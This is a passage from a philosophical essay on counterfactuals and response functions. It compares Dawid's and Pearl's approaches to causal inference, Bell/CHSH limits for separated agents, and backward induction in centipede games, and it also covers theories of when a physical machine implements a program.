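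For an agent, Dawid's method would use a single action variable and an indicator F for what controls the coin. F can be "someone shows the agent heads", "someone shows the agent tails", or "nobody interferes". The distribution of the action depends on F, but F itself has no probability. The probability that the agent pays when someone shows it tails therefore doesn't require dividing by P(tails), so it is defined even if the coin would never land tails by itself. In his comparison of the two approaches, Dawid lists the joint distribution of A(heads) and A(tails) as having "no parallel" in his own.

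This seems to be a better representation for non-realists than the ratio. It gives them a probability of paying on tails that they can check by showing the agent tails, without committing them to a claim about what would have happened in a run where the coin landed heads. It can also handle counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent on tails, because that is a new run, not an unrealised version of the old one. But it doesn't cover Omega's $10 game, which depends on both responses in the same run. Dawid would probably reply that a game nobody can check is not worth worrying about, but this game can be checked if the agent's sampler and noise are recorded.

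### The replies

Seven commentaries appeared with Dawid's article in 2000. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that the statistician David Cox thought Dawid had gone much too far, while Glenn Shafer regretted that Dawid had been too mild. James Robins and Sander Greenland, whose reply follows Judea Pearl's *Comment* (2000), objected that Dawid had concentrated on randomised experiments in which everyone takes the treatment they are given. They argued that researchers cannot avoid relying on counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, in observational studies and in trials where some patients do not follow instructions.

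Dawid's later version deals with some of these cases by adding an "intention to treat" variable, which is the treatment a patient would get if nobody intervened. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcome this change because it requires "stronger ontological commitments". They suggest thinking of the variable as something a researcher could observe just before intervening, though it sounds counterfactual when a doctor has overridden the patient's choice. For an agent, this would be like a researcher seeing that the coin has landed heads and then turning it over before the agent looks.

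Richardson and Robins are also wary of some counterfactual assumptions. They reject the common assumption that the unobserved errors in a system of functions are independent, because nobody can test it and it lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal. Their method uses potential outcomes but restricts only those under a single intervention at a time. For the agent, this would mean making assumptions about A(heads) and about A(tails), but none about how the two are jointly distributed. So a person can accept potential outcomes and still agree with Dawid that the last row of the table is a poor basis for a theory.

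Pearl replies that every mathematical function has a hypothetical meaning. Ohm's law, V = IR, for example, gives the voltage across a resistor at currents nobody has put through it. In his words, "the study of counterfactuals is merely a study of standard mathematical functions". He therefore agrees with Demski that writing something as a function brings in counterfactuals, but sees nothing suspicious about them. Scientists test Ohm's law by trying other currents.

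Dawid also called it fatalistic to suppose that a patient's responses to both treatments exist in advance. Pearl answers that the responses look fatalistic only if they depend solely on the patient's identity. If u stands for everything besides the treatment x that might affect the outcome y, including whatever happens after treatment, then y = f(x, u) for some function f. Each value of u determines one of the four functions from treatment to outcome, as in the table, so uncertainty about u becomes uncertainty about which function applies. For a language model, u includes the noise.

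The sharpest disagreement is about two questions that Dawid had contrasted:

- I have a headache. Will aspirin help?
- My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?

Suppose 60% of headaches go away with aspirin and 40% go away without it. Aspirin then raises the chance of relief by 20 percentage points. But among people who get relief after taking aspirin, the proportion who would still have had a headache without it could be anything from a third to 100%. If we also assume that aspirin never prolongs a headache, the proportion is exactly a third. Pearl calls this assumption monotonicity, and says that comparing experimental data with data from people who chose for themselves whether to take aspirin could show that it is false.

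Pearl also thinks the second question is directly testable. He interprets it as whether someone whose headache went away after taking aspirin will benefit from aspirin next time, which researchers can find out by following people through many headaches. This requires that people's characteristics stay the same over time. If the agents in the table kept the same function from one run to the next, a researcher could show each of them heads and then tails and see which ones repeat and which ones switch. If each agent draws a new function for every run, the test always gives the result expected from the agent that responds independently. The test therefore reveals lasting dispositions, but not the part of u that changes between runs.

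Pearl has a more general argument against Dawid's worry about untestable assumptions. Relying on such an assumption does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and if it does have them, they provide a test. But some practical consequences seem to provide no test. A court that decides whether a drug caused a particular patient's injury may award a large sum of money, yet later events may never show whether the court was right. The same is true of Omega's $10 game when nobody has kept a record of the noise.

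Pearl's comparison with imaginary numbers is more persuasive. Mathematicians use them to prove results about real numbers, and he thinks statisticians can use counterfactuals in the same way to reach conclusions they can test. But this is a reason to use the notation, not evidence that it describes anything. Someone who uses potential outcomes only as a tool for calculating average effects can accept this argument and remain a non-realist.

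### Two separated agents

Pearl claimed that deterministic functions have never failed to match large-scale data, except in quantum mechanics. But no record of a single agent's observations and actions can refute the claim that the agent has a function. Whatever the agent's conditional probabilities are, we can use them to choose its response to each observation separately, as in the third column of the table, and the resulting random function will fit.

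The situation is different with two agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are in rooms too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Each tosses a fair coin, looks at it, then pays or refuses. If both coins land tails, they win only if they make different choices. Otherwise, they win only if they make the same choice.

If each agent's action is a function of its own coin, we can write A(h) and A(t) for Alice's responses to heads and tails, and B(h) and B(t) for Bob's, counting paying as +1 and refusing as −1. To win whatever happens, they would need

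A(h)B(h) = 1, A(h)B(t) = 1, A(t)B(h) = 1 and A(t)B(t) = −1.

The product of the four left-hand sides is +1, because each response appears twice, but the product of the right-hand sides is −1. Any pair of functions therefore loses in at least one of the four cases, so Alice and Bob cannot win more than 75% of the time. Choosing their functions at random beforehand doesn't help, even if they do it together, because their win rate is then an average of rates that are each at most 75%.

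Physicists usually express this limit with a sum named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, or CHSH:

S = E[A(h)B(h)] + E[A(h)B(t)] + E[A(t)B(h)] − E[A(t)B(t)],

where E stands for the average over all runs. In any one run, the four products combine to give

A(h) × (B(h) + B(t)) + A(t) × (B(h) − B(t)).

If Bob's two responses are the same, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Either way, the total is +2 or −2, so its average, S, must be between −2 and 2.

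Each run reveals only one of the four products. To estimate E[A(h)B(h)], experimenters use the runs in which both coins land heads. These runs are a fair sample only if the functions are independent of the coins, which is the statisticians' ignorability assumption applied to pairs of responses. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results* (2026) calls the inequality for the unobserved outcomes trivial and also notes that statistical independence is needed to turn it into one that experiments can test.

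According to quantum mechanics, Alice and Bob can do better if they share pairs of entangled photons. Each measures the polarisation of one photon at an angle that depends on their own coin, then pays or refuses according to the result. For suitable pairs, the probability that the two results agree is cos² of the difference between the angles. Suppose Alice uses 0° for heads and 45° for tails, while Bob uses 22.5° for heads and −22.5° for tails. The difference is 67.5° if both coins land tails and 22.5° otherwise, so they win about 85% of the time however the coins land. Each of the first three averages is about 0.707 and the last is about −0.707, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83.

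Experiments have confirmed that the limit of 2 can be exceeded. Yet Alice pays half the time whether her coin lands heads or tails, exactly like the agents in the table, and her probabilities do not depend on Bob's coin. Any of the three columns would fit either agent's behaviour on its own. But no joint distribution over both agents' functions fits what they do together and is independent of the coins.

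There are four versions of S, depending on which of the four terms has the minus sign. Suppose that neither agent's probabilities depend on the other's coin. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that a joint distribution for A(h), A(t), B(h) and B(t) that matches the observed probabilities then exists if and only if all four versions are between −2 and 2. For this experiment, the limits are therefore both necessary and sufficient for response functions of this kind to be possible.

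For the agents in the table, having the functions return probabilities instead of definite actions removed the disagreement about unobserved actions, but it doesn't help here. If a shared hidden state determines each agent's chance of paying on each side of its own coin, and the agents then act independently, each agent's average response is between −1 and 1. By the same calculation, S is still between −2 and 2.

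Ordinary programs never break the limit. If Alice and Bob are programs on separate computers, with no communication or quantum equipment, each program together with its random numbers is a response function. So the result gives no reason to doubt that a language model has one. It does show that the general claim "every agent is a function of its own observations" has consequences that experiments can contradict, at least if we also assume that distant coins make no difference and that the functions are independent of the coins.

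### What a realist can give up

The physicist Asher Peres expressed one reaction in the title of a 1978 paper, *Unperformed experiments have no results*. On this view, when Alice's coin lands heads, A(t) does not exist, so the four products never exist together and the calculation cannot begin. *Counter-Factual Meaningfulness and the Bell and CHSH Inequalities* argues that Peres has to deny that it makes sense to speak of even an average result for an unperformed measurement. Denying only that the measurement has a definite result is not enough because, as we have seen, functions that return probabilities obey the same limit.

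A realist can instead give up locality, the assumption that Alice's action does not depend on Bob's coin or Bob's on Alice's. Suppose Alice always pays and Bob pays unless both coins land tails. They win every time, and S is 4. Once each response can depend on both coins, Alice and Bob act as a single agent that observes a pair of coins, and some random function always fits a single agent. The realist keeps facts about what Alice would have done given both coins, but the question "What would Alice have done on tails?" may have no answer until someone also specifies Bob's coin.

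Robins later worked on this option with Tyler VanderWeele and Richard Gill. Their paper *A proof of Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics using causal interactions* (2012) derives the inequality using methods that epidemiologists had developed to test whether one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. For example, one person's vaccine can protect a neighbour. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that, in Neyman's framework, the conclusion of Bell's theorem becomes the statement that a certain pair of treatments interfere. This is a problem for a realist because the interference would have to reach the other room faster than light.

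One could also keep locality and give up the assumption that the functions are independent of the coins. If whatever determines the agents' functions also influences the coins, the agents could have one pair of functions in runs where both coins land tails and a different pair in the rest, and win every time. Most physicists find this hard to believe, because the experimenters could choose the settings using almost anything, such as light from distant stars. A link between policy and observation is less strange in decision theory. In the transparent box case, a predictor creates the link by filling the box according to what the agent would do, but nobody has found anything similar in the laboratory.

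A realist might also deny that a measurement has only one result. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, Alice both pays and refuses when she measures her photon, in different branches. A function that returns a single action then misdescribes what she does even for the observation she makes. The realist can still give a complete physical description, but can't represent agents of this kind with such a function.

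Dawid's approach needs none of these changes. Statisticians who use potential outcomes usually assume that the treatments others receive don't affect an individual's response to their own. Dawid replaces this with the weaker assumption that the joint distribution of any group's responses depends only on the treatments that group receives. The quantum agents satisfy this assumption, because Alice's probabilities depend only on her coin, Bob's only on his, and their joint probabilities only on both. Dawid's four joint distributions, one for each pair of coin results, therefore describe the experiment correctly, although no local response functions that are independent of the coins could produce them.

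## How does game theory treat choices in situations that are never reached?

In the examples so far, a coin, a predictor or a researcher usually determines what the agent observes. In a game with several moves, a player's own choices can also determine what that player observes. Game theorists define a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every point where the player might have to move, including points that the player's earlier moves rule out. Even if Ann's strategy is to end the game on her first move, it must still assign an action to her second move.

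An ordinary plan doesn't cover situations that it rules out. Someone who plans to stay at home doesn't also plan what to order at the restaurant. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the conventional interpretation of a strategy doesn't fit the way game theorists use the term, and that this often causes confusion. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Rubinstein endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, the entry for Ann's second move might describe what Bob expects her to do there, since his expectation can be part of why she ends the game early.

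*Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) lists three things it could mean for Ann's strategy to include an action at a point the game never reaches. Ann may have planned the action before the game began, she may take it in the closest world where she gets to that point, or the other players may think she would take it. Only the second meaning requires a counterfactual fact. A non-realist can accept the first and third, since they concern a plan Ann actually made and beliefs the other players actually have, but must still explain what those beliefs are about.

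### A three-move centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, from 1981, has become the standard example in this debate. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, describes a family of these games. In the three-move version, Ann moves first, Bob second and Ann third:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
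| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end:

1. At her second move, Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops.
2. Bob expects this, so he compares 4 for stopping with 3 for continuing, and stops.
3. At her first move, Ann expects Bob to stop, so she compares 2 for stopping with 1 for continuing, and stops.

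Ann's strategy is therefore "stop, stop" and Bob's is "stop". The game ends after one move, and both players do worse than if they had both continued. Two of the three entries are never used. Bob's would matter if Ann continued at her first move. But Bob can't test Ann's second entry, because her first ends the game before he moves, so "stop, stop" and "stop, continue" always lead to the same play. In a centipede game with 100 moves, Ann has 2⁵⁰ strategies (more than a quadrillion) but only 51 ways of behaving, because all that matters is when she first stops, if she ever does.

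The argument for stopping at once nevertheless depends on Ann's second entry. If it were "continue", Bob could get 6 by continuing, and Ann could then get 3 by continuing at her first move. If Bob thinks Ann would continue at her second move with probability x, his expected payoff from continuing is 3 + 3x, so he should continue if x is above 1/3. Ann's first move therefore depends on what she thinks Bob would believe about an action she never gets to take.

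### Common knowledge of rationality

Players have common knowledge of rationality if they are all rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that in games where everyone can see all the earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that this result holds as long as the game has no relevant ties, meaning that no player is ever indifferent between outcomes they might have to choose between.

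In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies a complete strategy for every player. The theorem assumes what he calls substantive rationality, which requires players to act rationally at all their decision points, including those they know they will not reach. Material rationality requires this only at the decision points they reach.

Much of the debate about the centipede game concerns an apparent contradiction that Aumann describes. Common knowledge of rationality is supposed to make Ann stop at once, but the argument for this depends on what would happen if she continued, in which case the players would no longer have common knowledge of rationality. Aumann thinks this objection is unsound. He also shows that we can avoid it in the centipede game, because common knowledge of material rationality is enough to get the same result.

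Suppose the players have common knowledge of material rationality, and play could still reach Ann's second move. She would stop there, and Bob would have known this when he chose to continue, so he would have knowingly taken 3 instead of 4. Play therefore cannot get that far. If it could reach Bob's move, he would have to stop, and Ann would have knowingly taken 1 instead of 2. So she stops at her first move. This argument requires players to be rational only at points that they reach.

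It works only if we judge Bob by what he knows when he moves. Aumann gives an example with three states to show what goes wrong if we use what he knew before the game:

| State | Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | continue, stop | continue | Both continue, then Ann stops |
| β | stop, continue | continue | Ann stops at once |
| γ | stop, continue | stop | Ann stops at once |

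Before the game, Bob cannot tell α from β, and Ann cannot tell β from γ. In α, Bob continues and gets 3 when he could have had 4. He still counts as rational by the earlier standard, because for all he knew the state was β, where continuing would have given him 6 if he had got a move. He would have got 6 because Ann's strategy in β includes continuing at a later point, but her own first move prevents the game from reaching that point. Bob's bad move in α therefore counts as rational because of a part of Ann's strategy in β that nobody could ever test. Once Bob sees Ann continue, he knows that the state is α, so the payoff in β no longer justifies his move.

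### What would Bob believe?

Material rationality does not guarantee the backward induction outcome in every game. In another three-move game with the same order of moves, Ann and Bob always get the same amount. They get 2 each if Ann stops at once, 1 each if Bob stops, 0 each if Ann stops at her second move, and 3 each if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. But if Ann knows that Bob would stop if he got a move, she stops at once, because 2 is better than 1. Her choice is rational, and it is made at the only point anyone reaches.

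Bob's stopping could be rational. If Ann continued even though she knew he would stop, he might conclude that she was irrational and might well act irrationally again by stopping at her second move. If he thought the chance of this was above 2/3, he would be right to take 1 instead of risking 0. Yet Ann may be someone who would continue at her second move, and Bob may know that before the game starts.

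Robert Stalnaker's objection to Aumann's theorem is about cases like this. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on players' beliefs and on their policies for revising them after a surprise. Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, quotes him as accusing Aumann of equivocating between a causal "if" and an epistemic "if". Bob uses the causal "if" to describe Ann's disposition when he thinks that she would act rationally if she got a second move. The epistemic "if" applies to the separate question of what he would believe about her if he learned that her first move was irrational. Stalnaker holds that neither Ann's rationality nor Bob's knowledge of it requires Bob to keep his original belief after such a surprise.

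This is close to the difference between the function and the conditional probability. Ann's second entry is a value of her function, while Bob's belief about what she will do next, given that she has continued, is a conditional probability. If he was certain that she would stop at once, that probability has to come from a second layer of belief.

Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it. According to *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), the standard objection to backward induction is that players would have to keep their confidence in each other's future rationality even at points that only irrational play could reach. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that players need only know that everyone is rational at later points.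 If Ann's first move surprises Bob, he doesn't have to believe it was rational, but he does have to expect her next one to be. That is easier to accept in the games they study, which treat a player at different points as different players, than when the same Ann has just done something that seems irrational.

Halpern (2016; first version 2001), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, explains how Aumann and Stalnaker can both be right. Roughly, a player is substantively rational if, at every point in the game, they would be rational if they reached it, and the two theorists interpret this counterfactual differently. In the game with equal payoffs, on Aumann's reading, the rationality of Bob's entry depends on what Bob actually knows, which includes Ann's disposition to continue at her second move, so stopping is irrational. On Stalnaker's reading, it depends on what Bob would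 believe in the closest state where he gets a move, and there stopping can be rational. Halpern's formal model can represent both readings, and each theorist's result holds in it under suitable assumptions.

The disagreement is therefore about which facts to keep when we suppose that Bob gets a move, which is Goodman's problem again. Bonanno's 2021 paper discusses a game where two standard methods disagree about how Player 2 would reply. Player 1 can take 3 and end the game, or go on to a second stage, where one of his two moves earns him at most 2 and the other can earn him 4 if Player 2 replies badly. Backward induction ignores how the players reached the second stage and predicts one reply from Player 2. Forward induction assumes that a player who gives up 3 must be hoping for 4, and predicts a different one. Both methods predict that Player 1 will take the 3, so watching the game can't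 show which prediction about Player 2 is right.

### Bonanno's models without strategies

Bonanno (2013), in *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals*, avoids the question by removing strategies from the model. Each state specifies only the moves that players actually make. When a player has to move, they have beliefs about what will happen if they take each available action, and Bonanno judges their choice by those beliefs. Unlike in the usual models, he does not need to specify the players' initial beliefs or how they would revise them.

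The 2018 version drops the explicit treatment of time and allows games with ties. For the three-move centipede game, we can give the players these beliefs:

| Player to move | Belief about stopping | Belief about continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, first move | Ann gets 2 | Bob will stop, and Ann will get 1 |
| Bob | Bob gets 4 | Ann will stop, and Bob will get 3 |
| Ann, second move | Ann gets 4 | Ann will get 3 |

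Ann stops at once, so only the first row describes beliefs that anyone actually has. The second row describes Bob's beliefs in a play that Ann considers possible before she chooses, and the third describes Ann's beliefs in a play that Bob considers possible in the second row.

Bonanno proves that play follows backward induction if Ann is rational, has correct beliefs, is certain what will follow each of her actions, and believes that whoever moves next will meet the same conditions and will believe the same about the player after that, and so on. Conversely, every backward-induction outcome has a model that satisfies these conditions.

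Bonanno uses the material conditional in place of the function. "If I continue, Bob will stop" would then be trivially true if Ann had already decided to stop. But she hasn't decided, so she considers some plays possible where she continues, and she believes the conditional only if Bob stops in all of them. Taylor had suggested something similar for a non-realist agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. Ann also avoids the mistake in the Happy Dance problem, because she only checks whether the conditional holds in the plays she considers possible, rather than conditioning on it.

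Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) holds that deliberation requires reasoning about situations that the agent knows will never happen. Bonanno can reply that the agent does not know this while deliberating. He follows several philosophers who think agents cannot predict their own choices.

But Bonanno's result does not answer Stalnaker's objection to backward induction. Ann has to believe that if she continues, Bob will still expect her to act rationally next. Stalnaker denied that rationality requires Bob to expect this. Bonanno assumes that Ann has this belief and does not derive it from common knowledge of rationality, so he needs no theory of how Bob would revise his beliefs. This assumption is enough to explain why Ann stops, but it gives her no reason to think Bob would react this way.

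### What the models leave out

Suppose Ann stops because she believes that Bob would stop if she continued, but in fact he would have continued. A model with strategies can represent her mistake, but Bonanno's models cannot. The material conditional "if Ann continues, Bob stops" is true whenever Ann stops, and these models contain nothing else to compare her belief with. In the 2021 paper, Bonanno writes that they "do not have the resources" to say whether a belief of this kind is correct. He gives the example of someone who believes a vase would break if dropped because they think it is glass, when it is actually plastic. We could add a relation of closeness between states, but Bonanno sees no compelling reason to do so if the aim is only to predict what rational players do.

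His best example comes from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. The first two players can each pass or hand the move to a third player, who chooses left or right without learning which of them handed it over. If both pass, they get 1 each and the third player gets 2. If the first player hands over the move, he gets 3 if the third player chooses right and nothing if she chooses left. The payoffs are reversed for the second player. If the first player expects left and the second expects right, both pass, and nothing that happens contradicts either expectation.

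If the third player is assigned a strategy, at least one of the first two players must be wrong about what she would do. Bonanno's model can describe the whole game, and explain why the first two players both pass, without settling which of them is wrong. He mentions Joseph Greenberg's remark that the third player would refuse to say what she would do, since she does best when they both pass. A realist will probably say that one of the first two players is still mistaken, whether or not anyone finds out, and Bonanno's models give no reason to deny this.

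This is possible because payoffs in these games depend only on the moves players actually make. "Stop, stop" and "stop, continue" always earn Ann the same amount, so the difference between them matters only through other people's beliefs. If Omega offered Ann $10,000 for being someone who would have continued at her second move, her payoff would depend directly on that difference. A model that records only actual play and beliefs could not determine whether she should get the money.

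### When the agent's own choice prevents the observation

We can suppose that a coin landed tails by changing only the coin. But if Ann's strategy is to stop at once, supposing that she reaches her second move means changing something she did. She will probably stop next time if her hand slipped, but she may continue again if she misunderstood the payoffs. Her strategy's entry for the second move is "stop" in both cases. That entry passes the independence test but leaves out how she got there.

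A researcher could test the second entry in Ann's strategy by making her first move for her and then letting her choose. But Ann might act differently if she had chosen to continue herself. Statisticians set aside this kind of difference when they make the consistency assumption.

The problem grows quickly for agents that act repeatedly. An agent that chooses between two actions after each of ten coin tosses has 2,046 possible histories if it observes only the tosses, and 699,050 if it also observes its own past actions. Any deterministic policy rules out all but 2,046 of the larger set. We can ask what the agent would do in those 2,046 by supposing that the coins landed differently, but for the other 697,004 we first have to say why the agent departed from its policy, which the policy does not specify.

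## Is a program's output on an unseen input a logical fact or a counterfactual one?

If the agent is a computer program, its response to an input it never receives may seem less mysterious, because anyone with the code can work it out. Taylor made a similar point in her last reply to Demski, in the comments under *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. She wrote that if the observation is a sensory input, A(obs) = act is "a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual". She allowed that Demski's point made sense when the observation is itself a logical fact. She added that she was trying to avoid only logical counterfactuals, not causal interpretations of source code interpreters (the programs or machines that run the code). The exchange ended with Demski's reply, "Ahhh ok".

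The two-line program from the coin example returns "pay" on "tails". This follows from its text and the rules of the programming language, much as 7 + 5 = 12 follows from the rules of arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Supposing that these same two lines return "refuse" on tails would be a logical counterfactual, and it is a contradiction. Taylor adds the condition in the post that the program halts. If it runs forever on tails, A(tails) has no value, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs halt.

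Taylor's reading changes the result of the independence test, which a formula passes only if it could logically be either true or false however the coin lands. If A names the two-line program, A(tails) = pay cannot be false, any more than 7 can fail to be prime, so the formula fails the test and is not a real counterfactual. Demski's opposite verdict is right if A stands for whatever program this agent runs, because the agent might be running a different one.

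The reply also covers less of updateless reasoning than it seems to. To compare paying with refusing, an agent has to assign a value to both A(tails) = pay and A(tails) = refuse, and one of these is logically false. An agent that hasn't finished reasoning can treat both as open, but somebody who has already read the code needs a logical counterfactual to make the same comparison.

So Taylor and Demski were partly talking about different things. Taylor told another commenter that she wanted to be a non-realist about logical counterfactuals but a realist about some others. The non-realism described in her post is stricter, because on that view all there is to the matter is "the sequence of actions you take, and the sequence of observations you get". Someone who holds the stricter view can still say what the two-line program returns on tails, but it is less clear that they can say a particular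 agent runs that program.

### A program and a machine that runs it

Here is a second program, which agrees with the first on heads and differs on tails:

    if observation == "heads": return "wait"
    if observation == "tails": return "refuse"

We can call the first program the paying program and this one the refusing program. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to run each, shows both machines heads, watches both wait, and then melts them down. It is a mathematical truth that the paying program returns "pay" on tails. But the claim that the first machine ran the paying program is physical. It could have been false, and neither machine's behaviour is evidence for or against it.

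The engineer could have looked inside the machines and seen that the first one's memory contained "pay" and the second's contained "refuse". This is an actual difference between them, but a word in memory is an instruction only because of what the rest of the machine would do with it. If the processor ignored everything after the first line, or if its designers used "pay" as the command for refusing, a machine with the same memory contents would compute a different function.

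*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses electrical circuits that raise the same issue. Suppose one power supply keeps the voltage across a resistor at 10 volts, while another keeps the current through it at 2 amps. With a 5-ohm resistor, meters on both circuits read 10 volts and 2 amps. If someone replaced it with a 10-ohm resistor, the first circuit would have 10 volts and 1 amp, and the second would have 20 volts and 2 amps. The post argues that such a difference has a physical basis even though the actual behaviour is the same. That seems right, since the two supplies contain different parts. The same is true of the two coin machines. But philosophers of computation have found it surprisingly hard to say which physical differences make something a machine for one function instead of another.

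### Putnam's rock

The simplest account is that a machine implements a program if we can match its physical states with the program's states so that the two go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that on this account every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.

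Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock sits on a table for seven minutes. Heat, light and gravity from outside change the rock slightly all the time, so its complete physical state is different in each minute. If we call these states s1 to s7, we can define "A" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" as being in s2, s4 or s6. By these definitions the rock has gone through the right sequence, and ordinary physical causes led from each state to the next. The same method works for any other automaton and any other stretch of time.

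A rock doesn't take coins as inputs or hand over money, which limits the trick. Putnam claims that a system with inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. This is still a problem for a machine that only ever sees heads. Its whole history consists of reading heads and then waiting, so we can match it with a run of either the paying program or the refusing program. No physical state in that history has to stand for reading tails, because the machine never read tails.

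### Chalmers's conditionals

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that matching a single actual sequence isn't enough. The match must cover all the automaton's states, and for each state, if the system were in a corresponding physical state, it would have to go on to the right next one. Putnam's rock fails this test because, if someone had knocked it in the second minute, it would probably have entered a state that is not on the list, and the definitions give no reason to think the sequence would have continued.

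Chalmers found that even this requirement is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably moves through a series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays in one of many possible positions. Each dial position, combined with the clock, gives a different series of physical states. We can assign one series to the automaton's actual run and the others to the runs that never happen, and all the conditionals come out true. For automata with inputs and outputs, a system that records its inputs can satisfy the conditionals in a similar way, as long as it would also give the right outputs.

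Chalmers's solution was to require the physical system to have the same internal structure as the computation. A computer's state consists of many parts, such as the bits of its memory, and he required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The right transitions must follow for every combination of values. Just 20 two-valued parts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a mapping invented after watching one run will almost certainly fail for some of them.

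If this account is correct, Demski's point holds for physical agents. The first coin machine must satisfy several conditionals, one of which is that it would pay if it received tails. This is the observation counterfactual tails □→ pay. The function's value on tails is a matter of logic, but we need the counterfactual to say that this machine implements the function. Taylor's remark about source code interpreters is compatible with this, since she was not trying to do without causal facts about whatever runs the code.

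Some non-realists want to do without causal counterfactuals. *A philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets* declines to treat them as real, partly because they seem to imply violations of physical law. If the laws are deterministic, for instance, the coin could have landed tails only if the past had been different or something had broken a law, and physics does not determine which to suppose. It also rejects Pearl's causal graphs as extra structure, because several different graphs can fit one probability distribution. Someone with this view can accept everything Taylor said about the function A. But they can't use Chalmers's account to explain why the first machine ran the paying program, and must appeal instead to something like the contents of the machine's memory.

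### Maudlin's idle machinery

Before Chalmers wrote his reply, Tim Maudlin had described an uncomfortable consequence of requiring such conditionals. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), he imagines a machine, Olympia, that goes through the physical motions of a computation for one particular input. It would produce nonsense on any other input, so it doesn't satisfy the conditionals. Maudlin then attaches spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. The spare parts never move, because the input stays the same, but Olympia now satisfies the conditionals and counts as running the program. If someone jams the spare parts, it no longer does, although the other parts move exactly as before.

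Maudlin was arguing against the theory that running the right program is enough to make something conscious. On that theory, jamming a part that was never going to move could end Olympia's consciousness, but he thought that whether something is conscious at a given time should depend on what is happening in it at that time.

This is a problem more for theories of consciousness than for Chalmers's account of when a machine runs a program. Maudlin himself uses counterfactual conditionals to say when Olympia runs a program. Idle parts can also matter in more straightforward ways, as the agent's unused second line does in counterfactual mugging.

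Colin Klein (2008), in *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem*, offers a way to separate the two issues. On his account, a system can implement a program's run on some inputs without being able to handle all of them, so Olympia performs its one computation with or without the spare parts. By the same standard, a machine that could respond only to heads would perform the computation that the paying and refusing programs share on heads. That may be enough for a theory of consciousness, but it isn't enough to specify the agent's policy, because it gives a function with no value for tails.

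### Plus and quus

So far it has seemed that a realist who helps themselves to counterfactuals can say which function a machine implements. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on this too. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. We say that by "plus" they mean addition. But all their past answers also fit another function, which Kripke calls quus:

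- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone is asked for 68 + 57. They should say 125 if they have been adding and 5 if they have been "quadding". Kripke's sceptic asks which fact about them makes 125 the right answer. Their past answers don't settle this, and neither does any rule they told themselves, since a sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way.

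Kripke has two main objections to the natural answer, which is that they would have said 125. People's dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that anyone would die before finishing the sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would say can differ from what they should say. Someone who often forgets to carry is still adding, only badly, but if their dispositions defined the function, they would be computing some strange function perfectly.

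Kripke thinks the same problem arises for machines. A real calculator has finitely many parts, which can melt or slip. We call that a malfunction because we already have in mind a function it was supposed to compute, and we can't identify that function from the machine's physics.

Suppose the engineer loads the paying program into a third coin machine, which has a loose wire that would make it refuse if it received tails. A(tails) = pay is true of the program in its memory, but tails □→ pay is false of the machine. The engineer will say that the machine runs the paying program and has a fault. A stranger who finds it with no manual could equally say that it implements the refusing program and works perfectly. If Omega predicts by reading the code, it expects the machine to pay and hands over $10,000. If Omega instead runs an exact physical copy, the copy refuses and the machine gets nothing.

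So even for a realist, the function representation and the observation counterfactual can give different outputs. They agree when the machine works properly, which is probably why nobody in the exchange between Taylor and Demski had to choose between them. When they disagree, A(tails) = pay describes a design or an intention, and a non-realist might prefer that, since designs and intentions are actual things. But Kripke's sceptic doubts that the designer's intention determines the output on unseen inputs any better.

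### MacAskill's calculators

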